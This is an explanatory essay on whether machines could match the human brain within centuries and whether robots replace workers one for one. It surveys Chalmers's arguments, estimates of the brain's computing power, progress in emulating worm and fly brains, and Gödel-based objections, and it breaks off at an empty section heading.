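# Whether AI can match the human brain within a few centuries, and whether robots will replace workers one for one

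## What does it mean to match the brain or to replace a worker?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical machine that can do everything an average person's brain can do, at least as well. Many researchers and companies call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI; some call it strong AI. Machines have long beaten people at particular tasks, first arithmetic and later chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, says that the leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software, but still fail at some basic tasks. People disagree about whether this unevenness will ever go away, and about what would happen to jobs if it did.

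Doubters make three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that human-level AI is impossible. The second is that it is possible but centuries away. The third is that, whatever AI becomes, machines will not replace workers one for one, with a robot taking over each person's job. The first two claims contradict each other, but the third is consistent with either of them, and also with human-level AI arriving next year.

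### How machines learn

Nearly all current AI rests on neural networks, programs that loosely imitate the cells of the brain. A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. To train a network to recognise mugs, engineers feed it photographs with labels. An algorithm measures how far the network's answers fall from the labels, works out which way to shift each weight to shrink the error, and shifts them all slightly. After many rounds the early layers respond to edges and simple shapes and the later ones to whole objects, though nobody programmed those features in. What training drives down is the average error over the $n$ examples,

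$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's answer to example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for the gap between them. A low average promises good results in use only if the situations in use resemble the training examples. Researchers call a mismatch between the two distribution shift. The method also needs a great many examples. Andrew Ng, who once led AI work at Google and Baidu, observed in Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) that engineers show a computer thousands of mugs, which no parent has ever done for a child.

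A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word; software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses text from across the internet. Nobody has to label that text, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they also reward correct outputs. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits with large gains in mathematics, coding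 and science. An AI agent is a language model with a web browser, a memory and other tools that let it plan and act over many steps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. SWE-bench, for example, contains 2,294 problems from real open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes the project's own tests. A high score does not by itself show that a model is good at software engineering in general. The score may reflect memory if the answers have leaked into the model's training text, and it will be too low if the tests reject correct answers. SWE-bench had both faults. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts that OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark's human-checked version in February 2026. OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems and found material flaws in 59.4%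 of them, as well as signs that several developers' models could reproduce the official solutions. OpenAI had chosen those 138 because a strong model kept failing them, so the percentage does not describe the whole set. Although tests that reject correct fixes lower scores, systems often do better on benchmarks than in everyday use, a difference that researchers call the evaluation gap.

### What counts as matching the brain

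In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines human-level AI as AI "at least as intelligent as an average human". He stipulates that only behaviour counts, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or is disposed to produce. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) likewise judge a system by what it accomplishes and leave open how it does so.

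Copying the brain's internal workings is a much narrower goal than matching its abilities. Brain emulation, in Chalmers's usage, means simulating those workings closely enough to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. A successful emulation would by definition match the brain's behaviour, but a machine can match human performance without emulating a brain. A chess program, for example, can beat every grandmaster without working the way a grandmaster's brain does. Doubting that anyone will ever simulate a brain is therefore not in itself a reason to doubt human-level AI.

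Whether a machine understands is a separate question from whether it matches human behaviour. The philosopher John Searle rejected "strong AI", his term for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and understands. A person can agree with him and still expect machines to pass every test of behaviour. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, leave the question out of their survey of definitions because they see no test that could settle it. Chalmers sets it aside because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The question also matters little for replacing workers, since employers mostly pay for results. Below, "human-level AI" means AI that matches humans in behaviour.

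That standard covers everything the brain does, including controlling the hands and legs. Some popular definitions are narrower. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, speaks of the "cognitive" tasks that humans can do, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that this seems to leave out walking and handling things. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, sets the bar at AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which ties a machine's ability to the job market. Two forecasters can give dates decades apart solely because they use different definitions.

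### Which human?

Even when behaviour is the test, calling an AI "human-level" requires a human to compare it with. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that there is no standard human to use. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count or how to combine the scores. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

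Burnell and colleagues propose a convention for choosing which humans to compare a machine with. They would recruit a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, give them the same tasks and tools as the machine, and report what share of the sample the machine outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A machine above the median in all ten would be a strong candidate for human level. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would beat the median in all of them ($1/2^{10}$). Real abilities are correlated to some extent, which raises that share, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one.

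Tools make it harder to compare AI with people. Burnell and colleagues want to test an AI system as a whole, including any tools its developers built in, because developers often do not disclose the system's components and the model alone would not behave like the product people use. They admit that this is awkward, because it is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

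Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raise a more basic objection, that humans are specialists. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive and left them poor at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The response was that real brains have little of any of these and handle a tiny fraction of possible problems.

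Who wins that exchange matters little to the question of matching the brain, because a machine has to do what people do, however narrow that is. Chalmers made a similar argument in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be distorted by its focus on humans, and Chalmers replied that such a measure at least captures something humans care about. Majumdar's point is stronger, because no one can tell when a forecast should be checked if it doesn't specify what the machine will be compared with. But that is a reason to specify a standard, and a rough one is enough to distinguish a machine that can do nearly everything ordinary adults do from one that cannot.

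Specialisation matters for jobs because employers usually hire people who are far above average at one trade after years of practice, such as electricians and nurses. A machine that only equalled the average adult, like that adult, would have to learn the trade first.

### What counts as replacing a worker

A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. One-for-one replacement can mean that one machine takes over one worker's whole job while the rest of the workplace stays the same. It can also mean that one job disappears for every machine employers install.

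Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) found in *Robots and Jobs* that one new industrial robot in a local labour market in the United States coincided with a fall in employment of 5.6 workers. MIT News later gave a national figure from their research of about 3.3 workers for each robot added in manufacturing between 1990 and 2007. Both figures are above one worker per robot, but they measure lost employment across a labour market, so they don't show that a robot does any worker's whole job.

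A ratio of exactly one job lost per robot would not show that each robot does a worker's whole job either. A hospital with a hundred porters might buy ten robot carts to take over the linen runs, which used to fill a tenth of every porter's day, and then let ten porters go. It would have cut one job per cart, but no cart would do everything a porter does. Below, one-for-one replacement means that a machine takes over a whole job, unless the text says otherwise.

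### Holding one claim without the others

Even if human-level AI is impossible, a very limited machine can replace a worker one for one. A car-park barrier that reads number plates and takes card payments can do everything the attendant in the booth did, with nothing else in the car park changed. Driverless taxis have removed the driver but moved parts of the driver's job to other people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) counts three groups of people who support the cars of the American operator Waymo: agents who take passengers' calls, remote staff who tell a car what to do when it can't handle a situation, and gig workers who come out to shut a door that someone left open. Brooks also counts at least three humans for every delivery by a food robot, but this is a weaker example because one of them is the customer, who had to take the food from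 a human courier too.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson forecast that human-level AI would take two to four centuries, or about one if brain emulation succeeds. He also expected the resulting computers to be cheaper than brains and to displace them in almost all job tasks. If he is right, a machine might then replace each worker, or employers might by then have reorganized their workplaces around less capable machines so often that no jobs of the present kind remained.

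Suppose that human-level AI arrives within ten years. A care home might replace one night-shift assistant with a humanoid robot that works the same rota and performs the same duties. An insurer might use a single system to handle every claim, close its claims department and keep two people to answer to the regulator. Hundreds of the insurer's staff would then lose their jobs to one system, rather than each being replaced by a separate machine.

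### Who holds which view

Landgrebe and Smith hold that human-level AI is impossible. Earlier, the philosopher J.R. Lucas argued that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues say they have proved that creating human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast with the problem's size for anyone to solve it in practice. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof.

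Brooks is the best-known person who expects human-level AI to take centuries. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that it would take well over 100 years and maybe many hundreds, but he had first changed the question to ask about machines as conscious as humans, which is a higher bar than matching behaviour. A year later, Axios reported his date as 2200. Others expect it sooner. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long said 2029, Chalmers in 2010 put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and Alexander gives even odds by 2034 on his own definition.

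Doubts about one-for-one replacement come mainly from economists, few of whom argue from limits on what AI can do. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* (2015), David Autor set out to explain why work had survived earlier alarms, such as a 1961 *Time* story about "The Automation Jobless". James Bessen of Boston University, interviewed for Tech Brew's *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs* (2021), calls it a confusion to think that automation means replacing workers completely.

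## Why think a machine could do what a brain does?

The simplest reason to think human-level AI is possible is that human brains exist. If a brain is a physical system, then some physical system can do everything a brain does, and people might learn to build another. In 2010 Chalmers developed this idea into two arguments, one about copying the brain and one about evolution. He broke each into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

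### The emulation argument

The first argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulation of it would be human-level AI.

It follows that human-level AI will arrive before long, "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, a deliberately cautious figure when other writers were talking of decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban on the research. A technical obstacle doesn't count, because if emulation turned out to be too hard, the second premise would be false. The conclusion is therefore about what people will be able to do, so Chalmers would not be wrong if the world banned AI research in 2050 and never built such a machine.

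"Machine" here means a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and Chalmers sees no sign that the brain is an exception. He gives two reasons for the second premise. First, a computer can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale to any desired accuracy, an idea related to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, so it can simulate any machine built out of them. Second, science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating living machinery and has met no obvious limit. The third premise follows almost directly from the definitions of emulation and human-level AI.

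The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the point about physics supports that premise less than it seems to. Simulating a brain atom by atom would take more computing power than anyone has. To emulate one within centuries, researchers must be able to leave out most of the physics and still get the behaviour right. Experts disagree about how much detail a model can leave out, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Some think modelling every neuron would be enough, and others think the model would have to include individual molecules. Only experiments can settle this, and they haven't yet.

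### Which premise the critics reject

Lucas rejected the first premise, Dreyfus and Penrose the second, and Searle and the philosopher Ned Block the third. Chalmers replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that an artificial brain need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical processes, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. Human-level AI therefore remains possible, but if Penrose were right, no program on today's chips would achieve it.

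Searle and Block doubt that an emulation would have a mind, but a definition based on behaviour leaves that question aside. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) criticised some of the usual reasons for believing in "substrate neutrality", the idea that a mind can run on any material that supports the right pattern of activity. If he is right, there is less reason to think a simulated brain would be conscious, though it might still do everything a person does.

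A critic could also argue that something non-physical helps drive behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical does so, and little reason to think it would be impossible to emulate if it did. He does not consider the question settled.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later ran a symposium of 26 commentaries on the paper. In his reply, Chalmers counted about seven outright sceptics, of whom only three took on his arguments in detail. One of the three, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate within Chalmers's timeframe. Chalmers answered with what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates. By 2100 he expects good simulations of single cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allows a second century for whatever else matters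 inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

Three other commentators feared that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. Susan Greenfield thought it would lack understanding, Francis Heylighen a body, and Chris Nunn a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could give an emulation a robot body and contact with others or, with more resources, simulate its surroundings as well. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designers would first need complete knowledge of themselves. Chalmers thought that they could copy the brain by brute force, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy.

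The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) raised a different objection. Chalmers had used human-level AI as the first step towards a "singularity", in which machines design ever better machines until they far surpass people. Prinz argued that this reasoning proves too much. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they have probably arisen already and run many simulated worlds. We are then probably inside one, and our creators will destroy us before we become a threat to them. He thought a more serious problem was that humanity may die out for ordinary reasons long before any singularity. Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably leave most of their simulations unwatched, and so would have little to fear from them. He added that extinction is one of the "defeaters" his conclusion already allows for. That is a fair reply, but it means his argument doesn't establish how likely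 human-level AI is ever to exist.

### The evolution argument

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic might reply that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or enormous luck. Chalmers addresses the supernatural objection by specifying in his premise that evolution worked mechanically and without miracles.

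The objection that human intelligence evolved by luck is harder to answer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in the symposium that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on such a planet, so our existence is weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Chalmers replied that he leans towards the self-indication assumption, a principle that favours theories on which more beings like us exist, and so favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. He also agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that octopuses, which evolved intelligence on a separate branch, are evidence that luck of this kind cannot explain away. But octopuses are far from human level, so they are better evidence that evolution often produces some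 intelligence than that it often produces anything like ours. Chalmers decided to rely mainly on the emulation argument.

The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) had already objected that a talk by Chalmers confused natural selection with evolution inside a computer. The difference matters because natural selection had a rich environment and a test of success, survival, that nobody had to design. A programmer who wants to evolve intelligence has to build the environment and choose the test, and may choose badly.

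### How much computing does a brain do?

The same blog post argued that computers in 2009 were already far more powerful than the human mind but nowhere near intelligent, so they could not be lacking computing power. Checking whether they were more powerful requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating this. He uses FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

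The first method asks what it would take to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to perform tasks as well as the brain does. In its simplest form it counts the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, and allows a few operations for each one. With $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each, and 1 to 100 operations per signal,

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

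The second method takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts it less, because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

The third method sets a ceiling from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts at about 310 kelvin, so it can erase at most

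$$\frac{20}{1.38\times10^{-23}\times 310\times 0.69} \approx 7\times10^{21}$$

bits per second. An ordinary arithmetic operation erases many bits, which brings the ceiling in FLOP/s lower still. Carlsmith finds it unlikely that the brain's work needs more than this kind of ceiling, though he doesn't think the method airtight. The fourth method works from the amount of information that moves around the brain, and he discusses it only briefly.

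He concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives a less than 10% chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. He calls the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 chip performed about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have reached his central estimate. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra, a chip from 2025, at roughly $2\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic usual in AI. Half of one chip then supplies the central estimate:

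$$\frac{10^{15}}{2\times10^{15}} = 0.5.$$

The top of the main range, $10^{17}$, takes 50 chips, and $10^{21}$ takes half a million. Developers already train language models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so even half a million is not far beyond what the largest machines use.

These calculations assume that the chips never wait for data, but in practice they do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, well below what one Blackwell Ultra can perform. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and each chip has only 288 gigabytes, so storing it would take four to seven chips. With the same requirements per neuron, a model of a human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips for memory, although fewer than 200 could do the arithmetic.

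A machine with enough speed and memory still needs the right program. In a neural network the program is mostly the weights, and finding them takes far more computation than using them. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes about $10^{10}$ operations to classify one picture and took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go, trained on about five million games against itself. Faster chips allow more training, but somebody still has to find a task, data and a learning method that together produce the desired ability. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck. The blog post was right that speed was not enough, even though computers look more intelligent now than they did in 2009.

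### How far has brain emulation got?

Emulation could avoid the software problem, because researchers would copy a program that already works. They would need a wiring diagram of the brain (a connectome), recordings of neural activity in a living animal, and a computer model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues set a stricter standard than Chalmers. They count a model as an emulation only if it produces the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

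The most discouraging case is *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand, and nobody has built a model that reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a collaborative project started in 2011, has simulated a worm that can crawl but can't learn or follow a scent. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the neurons and connects them to a simulated body that senses its surroundings. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do.

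The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strong or fast most connections are. Researchers have to record the neurons at work to find that out, and the best recordings cover about half of them, for minutes at a time. Some signals also bypass the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. No simulation yet includes neuropeptides, an important group of these chemicals. Another team trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 steps, or some 15 seconds, ahead. They would need data from roughly 8,400 worms to reach 180 steps.

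Sceptics often cite the worm as evidence that emulation is hopeless. Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, replies in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the problem is collecting data, which is unusually hard with worms because they twist and swing their heads too fast for tracking software. He has a good case, since computers in the 1980s could already run 2,000 simple model neurons. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the worm as the test bed for a first serious attempt. But the worm does count against Chalmers's reply to Aleksander, because researchers who don't know which details matter can't be sure what to measure, and so need some of the theory before they can make the copy.

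Efforts to model the fruit fly's brain have gone better. Scientists mapped a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, after people spent 33 person-years correcting the computer's tracing. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model by a crude method (described in Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant. When they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to those that control feeding, and the model also reproduced grooming. Wiring alone evidently accounts for a good deal of what a fly does. But most of the virtual brain was inactive in these tests, and the model did not fly, learn or court.

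In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory in Virginia, presented a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The map took about ten years to make and contains more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to the Russian-language article *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can now follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that move the body.

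Six months earlier the San Francisco company Eon Systems had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a video of a virtual insect that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that events in the virtual world stimulate sensory neurons in Shiu's model. Every 15 milliseconds the software reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and uses them to set the fly's direction and speed. Separate controllers, trained to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. The company's engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and what the fly sees has almost no effect on what it does. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that wiring is enough to produce all of a fly's behaviour. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded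 a fly yet*, some neuroscientists accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

About two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted a pointed reply, *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network could compensate for the mismatched brain. The result revealed nothing about either animal. Behaviour is a sound test of whether a machine can do what a brain does, but it can't show that the machine does it in the same way. Mineault found the same weakness in the demonstrations that followed the male map, in which fly brains seemed to play video games. The fly brain in his title had learned only one track of a rhythm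 game and hardly used its eyes.

In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments, as the figures here, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues, show.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All | Crawling, steering towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 (female brain) | All | Feeding, grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Small regions of the cortex |
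| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Whole-brain scale, with guessed wiring |

The human model in the last row, from Fudan University in 2024, was more a test of computers than of neuroscience. It ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed and simulated about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the synapses a real one has.

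The cost of mapping brains is falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human checking. Asimov Press now describes a way to make the same map in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can swell the tissue until ordinary microscopes can trace its neurons, label each cell with its own combination of colours, and leave most of the checking to AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still be about $86 billion for a human brain.

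Recording neurons' activity is the harder problem. The best methods can follow about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to be possible in the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry. Janelia is investing in research on *Danionella*, a tiny fish with see-through skin and no top to its skull, because scientists can watch its entire brain at work. Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that Janelia may go from about 10 scientists working on the fish to 100 or more.

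Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that works, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the end of the century. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but its fly emulation left out so much that there is little reason to rely on that date.

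### How brain circuits differ from artificial networks

A unit in an artificial network passes on a single number. Most neurons in a human brain instead build up charge over time and fire a brief pulse when the charge reaches a threshold, so timing matters as well as quantity. Neurons also come in many types, each with its own mix of channels that let charge in and out. A digital model of a single neuron has at least hundreds of adjustable values, and a detailed one can have millions.

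Brains also keep rewiring themselves as they work. Developers usually stop changing a language model's weights when training ends, and the model then relies on the text it is reading for new information. Hormones and other chemicals can change how a whole brain circuit responds, which is one reason a hungry fly and a full one react differently to the same sugar. Standard artificial networks have no direct counterpart to this. A brain also stores memories in the same tissue that does the computing, while a computer chip spends much of its time moving data between memory and processor.

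Mineault points out that the repeating circuits behind a fly's eye closely resemble a convolutional network, a design engineers use to recognise images. He also notes that a fly's abilities come largely from wiring that varies little from one fly to the next, whereas learning plays a larger role in the cortex of mammals. A method that produces good behaviour from a fly's wiring diagram may therefore do worse with a mouse's.

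An emulation of the brain would have to measure and model these differences. They matter less for human-level AI in general, which need not copy the brain, but they weaken one popular argument for optimism, that artificial networks will equal the brain because they work like it.

### What the arguments leave open

Nobody has found anything the brain does that a machine could not do in principle. A critic who calls human-level AI impossible has to show that something the brain does is beyond any machine, or that the necessary resources will always be out of reach. The slow progress with worms shows neither, because researchers can say in some detail which measurements they lack.

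Chalmers's timeline of three centuries and Schons's of a few decades both depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so its progress so far is a poor guide to how fast it would go with substantial funding.

The arguments also don't show which method would succeed. The companies closest to human-level AI are not copying brains, so emulation could stall for a century without delaying them, and their success would not show that emulation works. Chalmers listed machine learning as one of several possible paths. The evolution argument gives it a little support, since training, like evolution, can find solutions that nobody designed. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and the whole living world to work with. A person can accept both of Chalmers's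 arguments and still expect today's methods to fall well short of what the brain can do.

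## Has anyone proved that human-level AI is impossible?

Some critics say they have proved that human-level AI is impossible. If they are right, no new chip or training method could achieve it, so the slow progress of brain emulation and the fast progress of language models are both irrelevant.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the case against language models into five claims about human-level language.

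| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| It is uncomputable | No program of any kind can produce it |
| It is intractable | A program can produce it, but not in a realistic time |
| It is unlearnable | A fast program exists, but a language model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data |
| It is not representable | No setting of a language model's weights produces it |
| It is not computation | Expecting a program to produce it is a category error |

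Such proofs do exist for simpler machines. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights, cannot represent certain functions however long it trains. For example, it cannot compute whether exactly one of two switches is on. They could prove this because they had exact descriptions of both the machine and the task. Adding another layer removes that limit.

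Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Guerzhoy takes the phrase as a comparison with n-gram models, which choose each word by looking up what usually followed the last few words in the training text. An n-gram model with a fixed window cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, but nobody has proved that language models are limited in the same way. Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that completing the words "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2, an early language model, and probably beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums the same year.

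The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more cautious argument about the time thinking takes. After any event, a thinker has to work out which of its beliefs still hold, and doing this exactly is intractable in general. This is one version of the frame problem. But people don't solve it exactly either. For example, someone who moves house may forget for months to tell the bank.

Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments amount to the claim that human-level language is unlearnable, even when they sound stronger. LeCun, for instance, argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent one, so the open question is whether it could learn one from text. Most such arguments are informal, but Lucas and Penrose, van Rooij and her colleagues, and Landgrebe and Smith have tried to improve on them by using mathematics.

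### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, with rules exact enough for a computer to check every step. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then some true statement cannot be proved in it. For any such system $F$, he showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, $G$, that amounts to "$F$ has no proof of $G$".

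Suppose $F$ proved $G$. Checking a proof takes only arithmetic, so $F$ could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts $G$. $F$ would then be inconsistent. If $F$ is consistent, it therefore has no proof of $G$. This is what $G$ states, so $G$ is true. Gödel also showed that a consistent $F$ cannot prove its own consistency.

Lucas applied this to minds in 1961. Suppose someone builds a machine meant to equal a human mind. A computer follows fixed rules, so the arithmetical statements it could prove are the theorems of some formal system $F$. A mathematician who studies the machine can write down $G$ for that system and see that it is true, but the machine can't prove it. The builder might add $G$ as an axiom, but that creates a new system with another true statement it can't prove. Lucas concluded that no machine can equal a human mind. Penrose developed the argument in books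 published in 1989 and 1994, and used it to support his view that the brain relies on physics no algorithm can reproduce. The argument still has followers. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) lists it first among challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer.

The standard reply is that the mathematician has not shown that $G$ is true. What the mathematician has shown is

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G,$$

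and $F$ can prove that too. To get from there to $G$ itself, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. That is reasonable for the short lists of axioms in textbooks. But if a person really is a machine, the relevant $F$ contains everything that person could ever prove, and nobody has written it down, let alone checked it for contradictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply as early as 1960.

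People can feel sure that their reasoning is consistent and still be wrong. Gottlob Frege, a careful logician, spent years building a system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that their reasoning at its best is sound. Even if that is true, they might be unable to prove that the system describing their reasoning is sound, which would put them in the same position as the machine. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve. He leaned towards the first option but did not think he had proved it.

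The argument also assumes that the machine never makes mistakes. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that Gödel's result doesn't limit how intelligent a fallible machine can be. A program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them, as people do, need not behave like a consistent formal system.

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would apply only to an ideal mathematician with unlimited time. A real person states a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and some program could print that list. Most adults never prove any theorem about formal systems, so a machine could match everything an average person does without meeting a case where Gödel's result matters.

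### The Ingenia theorem

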